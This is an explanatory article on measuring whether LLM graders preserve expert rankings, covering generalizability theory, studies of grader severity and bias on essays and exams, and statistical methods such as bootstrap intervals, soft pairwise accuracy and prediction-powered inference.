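Most swaps in a ranking don't change who fills a quota. If 30 students compete for ten places, swapping the top two has no effect on who gets in, but swapping the tenth and eleventh gives one student's place to another. Kendall's tau is still 0.995 after that single swap.

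One point is also a very small gap. An unbiased LLM whose total for each student has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points will put Ben ahead of Ana 41% of the time, and a second expert might put Ben ahead too.

Generalizability theory, a statistical method for tracing variation in marks to its sources, treats the two kinds of decision separately. In its simplest form, a mark is a sum of five parts:

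X = μ + s + g + sg + e

The overall average is μ, and s is how far the student's work is above or below it. The grader's severity is g, and sg is the grader's bias for or against that student's work. The last term, e, varies each time the grader marks the same work. The difference between two students' marks depends on g only if the students had different graders.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains which coefficient suits which decision. With one grader and one marking, the generalizability coefficient, for relative decisions, is

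σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sg) + σ²(e)]

and the dependability coefficient, for absolute decisions, is

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(g) + σ²(sg) + σ²(e)]

Each σ² is the variance of one part. Both coefficients range from 0 to 1. Only the dependability coefficient falls when graders differ in severity, and it also applies to a ranking in which each student has a different grader.

A pass mark puts some students at more risk than others, since severity changes the result only for those close to it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore uses a version of the dependability coefficient for a particular pass mark λ. Its standard formula is

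Φ(λ) = [σ²(s) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(s) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

where σ²(Δ) is the sum of the three error variances. The coefficient is lowest when the pass mark equals the average, because that is usually where most students are.

### How much LLM essay graders differ in severity

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured these variances in an audit of essay grading, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve LLMs from four companies each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five skills. The reference scores came from the websites where students had submitted the essays for correction. Eleven of the LLMs also scored 1,400 English school essays that two trained people had marked.

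The LLMs' average scores on the Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all twelve LLMs fell between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the harshest and most generous LLMs differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas the two trained people differed by about 1%. Part of this difference is expected because the largest gap among eleven graders will usually exceed the gap between two. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the LLMs still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

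The table shows where the variation in the Portuguese scores came from. It leaves out a small component for differences between essay topics.

| Source of variation | Variance | Can change the order when one LLM marks everyone on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay | 13,716 | This is the order to be measured |
| Severity of the LLM | 4,048 | No |
| Extra severity on a particular topic | 245 | No |
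| LLM's bias for or against a particular essay | 3,471 | Yes |
| Differences between repeated markings | 1,877 | Yes |

These figures give a generalizability coefficient of 0.72 and a dependability coefficient of 0.59 for one marking by one LLM. If the pass mark were 200 points from the average, Φ(λ) would be 0.85.

Two students' essays illustrate the difference between 0.72 and 0.59. Suppose one essay's average score across many LLMs is 100 points higher than the other's. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single LLM that grades both essays will put the weaker one ahead about 17% of the time. If a different LLM, chosen at random, grades each essay, this rises to 24%. These figures exclude any error that all the LLMs share, because the averages contain it too.

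Averaging three marks from the same LLM for each essay would raise the generalizability coefficient only from 0.72 to 0.77, because averaging doesn't remove the LLM's bias towards an essay. Averaging one mark from each of three LLMs would raise it to 0.88. Kishore finds the same contrast in simulated data, where five marks from one model raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78 and one mark from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

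A school can also end up with two graders by accident. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. If a school upgraded halfway through marking, students in the second half would lose places to equally good students in the first.

At a pass mark of 600, a grader's severity alone can decide most results. Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, meaning that the human reference had passed them. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how far Nova Lite's scores were too low, and added that amount back. Wrongly failed essays fell to 10% of the total, but wrongly passed ones rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all essays still got the wrong result. This correction moves every score by the same amount, so it can't fix errors on particular essays.

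In some of the tests, the LLMs' severity also varied with the quality of the work. In two of the four sets of English essays, they were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and in another set they were harsher on weak essays. A single correction would then be too large for some students and too small for others.

These results fit earlier work. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) of 4,315 essays, in which LLM graders were adequate for ranking but less reliable for judgements against a fixed standard.

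### Two courses with different results

A correlation of about 0.5 leaves many students out of order, but LLMs and human graders sometimes agree much more closely. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, Ting and O'Briain (2025) had two LLMs regrade four homework assignments from ten students in a final-year astronomy course. Each assignment had about eight coding questions, and the LLMs saw the lecturer's solutions. The human graders were senior undergraduates.

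Ting and O'Briain averaged each student's four scores and fitted a straight line relating the LLM averages to the human ones. R², the square of Pearson's r, was 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so r was 0.91 and 0.79 respectively. They interpreted Claude's result as largely preserving the students' ranking.

This is plausible, but ten students are too few to be sure. A 95% confidence interval for Claude's r runs from about 0.66 to 0.98. Even if the true r is 0.91, the relation between r and tau for normally distributed scores implies that about six of the 45 pairs of students would be swapped.

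Claude was usually harsher than the human graders, and the line relating its scores to the human averages had a slope of 1.59. A one-point gap between two students' human averages therefore became about 1.6 points under Claude, so weaker students lost more. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order, but it does change letter grades. Ting and O'Briain used the line to move the grade boundaries, and most students would then have received the same letter from Claude as from the human graders. However, they fitted the line to the same ten students, so the correction still needs to be tested on others. Claude may also have been right in some of the disagreements, since it often found real errors in students' code that the human graders had missed.

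Agreement was much weaker on Sapkota and Murshed's discrete mathematics exam, which included proofs, probability and algorithms. They gave six model configurations from 2026 the questions and marking scheme. Each graded the exam under a strict policy, which required complete justification, and a generous one, which gave credit for valid ideas even if poorly presented. The table compares the exam totals the models gave students with those the human graders gave.

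| LLM grader | Strict: mean absolute error | Strict: Pearson's r | Generous: mean absolute error | Generous: Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.66 | 0.58 | 8.00 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.46 | 0.01 | 8.16 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.70 | 0.38 | 11.79 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 15.96 | 0.46 | 11.25 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.29 | 0.48 | 11.14 | 0.46 |
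| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.39 | 0.46 | 13.75 | 0.44 |

The generous policy reduced the error for every model, but it changed r by 0.03 or less for four of the six. One would expect this if the policy mainly made the graders less severe.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error of the twelve set-ups under the generous policy, but it ordered the students better under the strict one, where its r was 0.58. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-smallest error but an r of only 0.20. An instructor who chose a grader by its average error could therefore pick one that hardly distinguishes strong students from weak ones.

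With 28 students, the difference between correlations of 0.58 and 0.34 could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.26 to 0.78 and −0.04 to 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, even an r of 0.58 means that only about 70% of pairs of students are in the same order in both sets of scores.

Correcting for severity would not solve this. The error that remains after removing a grader's average bias has a standard deviation of at least

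√(RMSE² − MAE²)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error and MAE the mean absolute error, because the average bias can't be larger than the MAE. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gives at least 8.5 points under the strict policy and 7.0 under the generous one. The average gap between neighbouring students was 1.1.

### Matching the marks but not the order

A grader can match the average and spread of the human marks and still get the order completely wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) give the example of five essays with marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A grader that awards the same five marks in reverse order matches the average and spread exactly, but its Spearman's rho is −1. A lenient grader of short answers can make the opposite error, scoring the answers too high but ranking them correctly.

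A less extreme case comes from Durham University. Five LLMs graded 55 scripts, some written by students and some by AI systems. Each script contained five short physics essays. Five experienced markers had graded the same scripts out of 100 without knowing who wrote them. The LLMs graded first without guidance, then with the markers' guidance, and finally with that guidance plus five example scripts and their human marks. In the table, the error and rho compare the LLMs' average mark for each script with the markers' average.

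| Grading | Average mark | Standard deviation of marks | Mean absolute error | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – | – |
| LLMs without guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| LLMs with guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| LLMs with guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The examples brought the LLMs' average close to the human average and cut the error by three quarters, but rho stayed near zero. Two human markers differed by 6.8 marks on average, so an error of 3.2 might look better than human performance.

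A grader could have a smaller error than the LLMs without reading the essays. The markers' individual marks had a standard deviation of 6.1 and hardly agreed, so each script's average over five markers was close to the other scripts' averages, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 at most. A grader that gave every script 66 would be off by about 2.3 marks, while the five LLMs, given examples, were off by 3.0 to 5.9.

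The near-zero rho is weaker evidence against the LLMs than it seems, because the markers didn't agree on an order either. Rho between two of them averaged only 0.054. The reliability of an average over k markers is approximately

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is 0.22 for five markers. Even a grader that perfectly measured whatever quality the markers agree on could expect a correlation of only √0.22, or 0.47, with their average. The confidence intervals for the LLMs' rho were also wide, at about ±0.26. The experiment therefore can't show whether LLMs are able to rank these essays, but it does show that matching the human marks is no evidence that they can.

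Some essays are easier to order. On the English essays Sunkavalli used, the two trained human graders' marks correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set, and the best LLM's marks correlated with one of those graders' marks at 0.51 to 0.69.

Yeadon and colleagues also found much better agreement in other formats. For 771 answers to university exam questions, graded without a solution, rho ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. For 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 without a solution and from 0.82 to 0.89 with one. These figures describe agreement on single answers, all written by older AI models, so they don't show how well the LLMs would rank students.

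For plots from a programming course, rho between LLM and human marks was 0.84 to 0.91. Human markers also agreed well with each other on these plots, with a rho of about 0.8. The submissions varied widely in quality, which made many pairs easy to order. The students' work averaged 64.3 out of 70, and the AI-generated work averaged 40.7.

The school and textbook questions also showed that an order can stay largely right despite large errors in the marks. When the researchers supplied a wrong solution, the average error of the LLMs' combined marks rose from 12.7% to 31.6% of the available marks, but rho fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. The LLMs withheld marks from correct answers that didn't match the wrong solution, but still tended to rank better answers above worse ones.

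### When earlier students' work affects a grade

All these comparisons assume that an LLM applies the same standard to every student. It may not if it marks a whole class in one conversation, because earlier students' work and grades remain in its context, the text a model takes into account when it responds.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using students' reports on research papers in a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports in three ways: each in a separate conversation, all in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers repeated each procedure three times and averaged the grades.

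They compared the results using the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, which ignores any overall shift in severity.

| Grading procedures compared | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate conversations and alphabetical order | 0.374 |
| Separate conversations and reverse order | 0.511 |
| Alphabetical order and reverse order | 0.532 |

Some variation would occur anyway, since an LLM can give the same report different grades on different occasions. But when Grok graded all 180 reports from the course in separate conversations, the correlation between any two runs was at least 0.67. Averages of three runs should agree more closely than single runs, so the lower figures in the table suggest that earlier reports do affect the ranking, in which case a student's place could depend on a file name.

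It is less clear whether separate conversations bring the ranking closer to the human one. Teaching assistants had apparently given 12 of the 50 reports a B or lower. Grok put five of these in its bottom fifth when it graded reports separately, four when it graded them in alphabetical order, and three in reverse order. Guessing would put two or three there. The human ranking was also uneven, because only one of five teaching assistants graded each report, and some may have been harsher than others.

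If an LLM becomes stricter or more lenient during a long conversation, students graded at the beginning and end are held to different standards, so the grader's severity can affect their ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each batch of reports. This prevents one batch from influencing the next, but reports within a batch can still affect one another unless each has its own conversation.

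## How to test whether the order is preserved

A test of an LLM grader is most useful if its examinees are about as close in ability as the ones the grader will later rank. When the grader reverses an expert's order for two examinees, the test also has to distinguish reversals that count against the grader from those that any second expert might produce.

### The procedure

1. **Choose examinees who are close to one another.** If the grader will compare versions of one model, test it on versions of one model. A wide spread in ability would inflate tau, as it does on the chat leaderboards.

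2. **Have at least two experts grade a shared sample independently.** Their agreement shows how much to expect of the LLM. In *Judge's Verdict*, for example, Han and colleagues compared each LLM with an average kappa of 0.801 between human graders. For rankings, calculate tau between the two experts, then between the LLM and each expert. Comparing the LLM with the experts' average instead gives it an unfair advantage, because an average of two people is less noisy than either of them.

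3. **Fix the smallest gap that matters, and the number of questions.** Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between two examinees' scores on single questions. An 80% chance of resolving a true gap of Δ points takes about (2.8 × s/Δ)² questions. If s is 40 points and Δ is 5, that is about 500 questions.

4. **Grade the same answers with the LLM.** Settle the model version, prompt and settings first, since the best of many settings will look better than it is. For *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim froze the prompt, the sample and the analysis code before they requested any of the verdicts they analysed. They also used the human votes alone to decide which pairs were resolved.

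5. **Compare the gaps, then the order.** Put an interval on every gap and examine each swap separately.

### Why a significant tau is weak evidence

Statistical software usually reports tau with a p-value, the probability of a tau at least that high if the two rankings were unrelated. Seven examinees can be ranked in 5,040 orders. One matches the reference exactly and six differ from it only by a swap of two neighbors, so a random order would be this close to the reference 0.14% of the time. A result like the one in *SciEx* is therefore unlikely to be chance, but few people would have expected a capable language model to rank exams at random.

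The test is also easy to pass. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 174 (3.5%) differ from the experts' order by four swaps or fewer, so a tau of only 0.62 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

Suppose a grader correctly separates the best three examinees from the other four but orders each group at random. It gets all 12 pairs between the groups right, so only the nine pairs within the groups can be wrong. Half the time it will make four swaps or fewer and still pass the test.

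### Putting an interval on a gap

Suppose two examinees answer 154 questions, as in *SciEx*, and the expert puts one of them 5.7 points ahead. If the difference between their scores on single questions has a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × 40 / √154 = 6.3 points

The interval for the gap between the two examinees runs from −0.6 to 12.0 points. It includes zero, so the pair is unresolved, and if an LLM grader swaps the two, that isn't evidence that it ranks them wrongly. But the examinees aren't known to be equal either. If the smallest gap that matters is 5 points, the true gap could be smaller or larger than that. It would take about 390 questions to have an 80% chance of resolving a true gap of 5.7 points.

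Resampling, also called the bootstrap, gives intervals for gaps, ranks and tau together:

1. Draw 154 questions at random from the 154, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take both graders' grades for every examinee.
3. Recalculate the averages, gaps, ranks and tau.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity is its interval.

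The second step keeps each question's grades together because examinees tend to find the same questions hard. If two examinees' scores each have a standard deviation of 40 points and their correlation is 0.5, the difference between the scores also has a standard deviation of 40 points. Drawing questions separately for each examinee would ignore the correlation and widen the margin from 6.3 points to 8.9. If the questions come in blocks that share a topic or a text, drawing whole blocks is safer.

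Han and Kim resampled their Arena comparisons in this way, keeping each human vote together with the five graders' verdicts on the same answers. The median tau was 0.67, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72, below the 0.8 they had predicted.

Resampling the data to get a confidence interval for tau adds noise to averages that are already noisy, so examinees with close scores swap ranks more often than they would in a fresh test. Most resampled values can therefore be lower than the observed tau. The interval also leaves out the variation between an AI system's attempts at the same questions.

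### Three kinds of swap

A swap can occur in an unresolved pair, in a resolved pair through noise, or in a resolved pair through examinee-specific bias. The table gives an invented example of each, with 154 questions and a margin of 6.3 points for both graders. A negative gap means the LLM put the expert's second-placed examinee ahead.

| Kind of swap | Expert's gap | LLM's gap | Likely effect of more questions |
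|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved pair | 5.7 (−0.6 to 12.0) | −3.8 (−10.1 to 2.5) | Shows which examinee the expert prefers, if either |
| Resolved pair, noise | 8.0 (1.7 to 14.3) | −1.0 (−7.3 to 5.3) | The LLM's order corrects itself |
| Resolved pair, bias | 8.0 (1.7 to 14.3) | −9.0 (−15.3 to −2.7) | The LLM's wrong order becomes more certain |

Resolving the first kind requires more expert grades. For the other two, the expert grades already establish the order, so only the LLM needs to grade more questions. With 1,000 new questions of the same type, the margin of error on the LLM's gap would shrink to 2.5 points. The swap was noise if the gap then turns positive, or bias if it stays clearly negative. The data in the second row are consistent with either explanation, because the LLM's interval includes both positive and negative gaps. Having the LLM regrade the same answers is a weaker check,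 because it would repeat any consistent mistakes.

Bias can also occur without a meaningful swap. In the first row, the LLM's errors favour the second examinee by 9.5 points. If that difference also has a margin of 6.3, its interval runs from 3.2 to 15.8. The LLM then clearly favours the second examinee relative to the expert, although nobody knows yet which examinee is better. The error difference is therefore worth calculating for every pair, swapped or not. A second expert helps here too, because the first may be the biased grader.

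Balog and colleagues compared search systems that use an LLM to rank documents with artificial "oracle" systems that draw on the human relevance labels. The oracles ranked higher under the human labels, but the LLM graders ranked every LLM-based system above them, a reversal too large to be noise. Drawing on the human labels gave the oracles an advantage under those labels, so the size of the reversal overstates the graders' bias in ordinary comparisons.

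With several graders and examinees, a statistical model can estimate severity and examinee-specific bias together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute. Each grade depends on an underlying score:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(examinee) + β₃(grader, examinee)

The β₁ term is the grader's severity, β₂ is the examinee's quality and β₃ is the grader's bias for or against that examinee. Cutpoints c then turn φ into grades:

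logit P(grade ≤ j) = c(j) − φ

If φ equals the cutpoint for grade 5, half of the grades will be 5 or lower. A grader whose severity lowers φ by 0.5 will give a 5 or lower 62% of the time.

The model gives a range of plausible values for each term. A user can also set a range around zero within which differences are too small to matter, and treat two graders as equivalent if all the plausible values fall within it. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, but agreement rose substantially once the model removed differences in severity, so most of the disagreement would not have affected a ranking. All the examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how real graders behave.

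### Giving credit for near-ties

Tau counts a swap between near-equals as heavily as any other. Researchers in machine translation, who have long compared automatic metrics with human ratings, developed a measure that doesn't. They had been using pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric orders as people do, which equals (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy:

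SPA = average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p comes from a permutation test. In each of 1,000 rounds, the test swaps the two examinees' scores on each question with a 50% chance, then recalculates the gap. p is the share of rounds in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. It is close to 0 if the first examinee is clearly better, close to 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if they are indistinguishable.

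The next table shows the credit for several pairs, assuming a margin of 6.3 points for both graders and bell-shaped errors.

| Expert's gap | LLM's gap | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 5.7 | −3.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.00 |

A grader loses only a quarter of the credit for swapping two nearly equal examinees, but more for ordering them correctly with false confidence. The fourth pair gets little credit even though it is unresolved, because the gap between the expert's scores falls just short of the usual threshold.

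The finer scale also helps in choosing a grader. On English-to-German translations from 2022, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracy values, and five were tied on one value. With soft pairwise accuracy, each metric had its own value, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. In 2024, the field's main annual comparison of metrics made soft pairwise accuracy its official measure of how well metrics rank systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) lists both measures among those that have recently gained prominence.

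Soft pairwise accuracy still gives easy pairs nearly full credit, which raises the average. As the number of questions grows, every p approaches 0 or 1 and the measure approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy, so values from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

If only the top of the ranking matters, one option is the top-weighted tau used for search systems. Another is rank-biased overlap:

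RBO = (1 − w) × Σ w^(d−1) × A(d)

A(d) is the share of examinees that the two top-d lists have in common, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight declines down the list. With w = 0.5, swapping the first two of five examinees lowers the measure from 1 to 0.50, while swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.98. Because w has a large effect on the result, it should be chosen in advance. For someone who only wants to identify the best examinee, the clearest figure is the expert's average for the expert's top examinee minus the expert's average for the LLM's top examinee.

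### Combining a few expert grades with many LLM grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample with both kinds of grades to correct a large sample with LLM grades only:

estimate = LLM's average on the large sample + average of (expert − LLM) on the small sample

Suppose the LLM accepts 70% of an examinee's 2,000 answers. On 200 other answers, it accepts 71% and the expert accepts 65%. The estimate is 70 − 6 = 64%. Because each examinee gets a separate correction, the method removes examinee-specific bias as well as severity. With N answers in the large sample and n in the small one, the variance of the estimate is

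Var(LLM)/N + Var(expert − LLM)/n

Adding more LLM grades shrinks only the first term. A refined version gives the LLM grades less weight when they are unreliable, down to zero.

An alternative for right-or-wrong grading is to correct the scores using t and f, the rates at which the LLM accepts correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues provide intervals for this correction that account for the uncertainty in both samples. Estimating t and f once and using them for every examinee saves labels, but Fiedler recommends first checking whether t − f differs between examinees. In the biology test where LLM graders reversed the order of two models, t − f under Mistral Large was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. The interval for the difference ran from 0.13 to 0.46, which excludes zero and is strong evidence against using shared rates. An interval that includes zero is reassuring but doesn't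 prove that the rates are equal.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from scores to ranks. It gives each of k examinees a rank set, which is the range of places that examinee might hold. The best place in the range is 1 plus the number of examinees that are clearly better, and the worst is k minus the number that are clearly worse.

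A gap must be larger to count as clear here than it would for a single pair, because all the rank sets should be right at once. Suppose five examinees average 80, 72, 61, 59 and 48, and the standard error of the difference between any two averages is 3.2 points. If each pair is judged separately, any gap above 6.3 points is clear, so only the third and fourth places are in doubt. For 95% confidence that all five rank sets are right, this method requires a gap of about 10.7 points. The first two examinees, who are eight points apart, then share places 1 to 2, the next two share places 3 to 4, and only the last has a definite place.

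Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 chatbots with votes from Chatbot Arena. In each trial, GPT-4 judged 6,336 comparisons, and the combined method also used the human votes on 990 of them. The reference rank sets came from the human votes on all 6,336. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely place differed from the reference for seven of the 12 chatbots, including the top two. Adding the 990 votes reduced that to three. GPT-4's own rank sets were narrower, which made them look more certain, but they were wrong more often.

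Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 votes also worked better than using the votes alone, but adding verdicts from GPT-3.5 did not. The method's guarantee assumes that both samples come from the same source, and it strictly holds only for large samples.

### How many expert grades an LLM can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. For right-or-wrong grading, LLM grades can multiply the value of a random sample of expert grades by at most

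1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the expert's and the LLM's grades on one examinee's answers. This holds for every unbiased method that treats the grader as a black box, however many LLM grades it uses.

Their main theorem applies when the grader's share of right verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the examinee's share of right answers. In that case r² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2. With 200 expert grades and unlimited LLM grades, an estimate can be no more precise than one from 400 expert grades, so the LLM can replace at most half of the expert grades.

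The actual saving is often smaller. Suppose an examinee answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the grader misjudges ten of the answers. If it rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones, r is 0.44 and the factor is 1.25. If it rejects ten correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the factor is 1.8. The grader agrees with the expert 90% of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels a grader can save.

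In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The theorem allows larger savings when grading is easier than answering, such as when the grader has a reliable reference answer. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the examinee, the limit rises to 4. The limit applies to the score of a single examinee. A ranking needs no correction if the grader's bias is the same for everyone, but checking this requires expert grades.

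### Intervals without expert grades

When there are no expert grades, resampling the LLM's grades gives an interval for the LLM's ranking, not the true one. Vossler and colleagues also account for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. Their Bayesian model assumes that a grader usually gives a grade close to the right one, but allows its error rates to vary between examinees by an unknown amount. The resulting intervals account for all graders that are plausible under the model.

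The table shows how often a 95% interval contained an examinee's true rank.

| Benchmark | Resampling only | Model with doubt about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 73% | 92% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

The model's intervals are wider and reflect the real uncertainty much better, though they are still too narrow on Omni-MATH. If a ranking changes a lot when the assumptions about the grader are loosened, as it did on MMLU-Pro, the user needs either firmer knowledge of the grader or some expert grades.

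### A study of grades that did not test rankings

Even a careful comparison with experts may not show whether LLM graders preserve the experts' order. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of prompting LLM graders on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The study measured the mean absolute error of individual grades as a percentage of the grading scale. A single prompt containing the marking scheme generally did at least as well as more complicated methods. With GPT-4.1, this prompt's error ranged from 3.8% on the DNA tasks to 13.4% on the essays.

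On the essays, that grader's error was 3 percentage points lower than three non-experts' error, and on the biology answers the difference was not significant. The study also reports each grader's overall bias on each benchmark, which is closer to severity than to bias for or against particular examinees.

Dev and colleagues did not rank the examinees, although two of their datasets would have allowed it. In one, seven AI models made ten attempts each at the DNA tasks, and in the other, 24 models wrote responses to harmful requests. If the 3.8% error held for each of the seven models separately, the grader would correctly order any two whose average grades differ by more than 7.6% of the scale, because the error in a model's average can't exceed its mean error on single grades. But 3.8% is an average over all seven models, and the error for one of them could be much larger. The study supports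 using a simple prompt to get accurate grades, but it doesn't show which prompt ranks examinees best.

### What to report

A report of rank agreement should contain:

- the number of examinees, how they were chosen, and each one's average under both graders
- the number of questions, and whether both graders saw the same answers
- who the human graders were, how many graded each answer, and the tau between them
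- the LLM's version, prompt and settings, and how many other settings the researchers tried
- the smallest gap that matters, and whether they fixed it before seeing the LLM's grades
- an interval for every gap, and the number of resolved pairs
- tau with its interval, over all pairs and over the close ones
- the number of swaps among resolved pairs, with the gap and the error difference for each
- any correction of the LLM's grades, and the number of expert grades behind it
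- severity and agreement on single grades, if anyone will use the scores as well as the order
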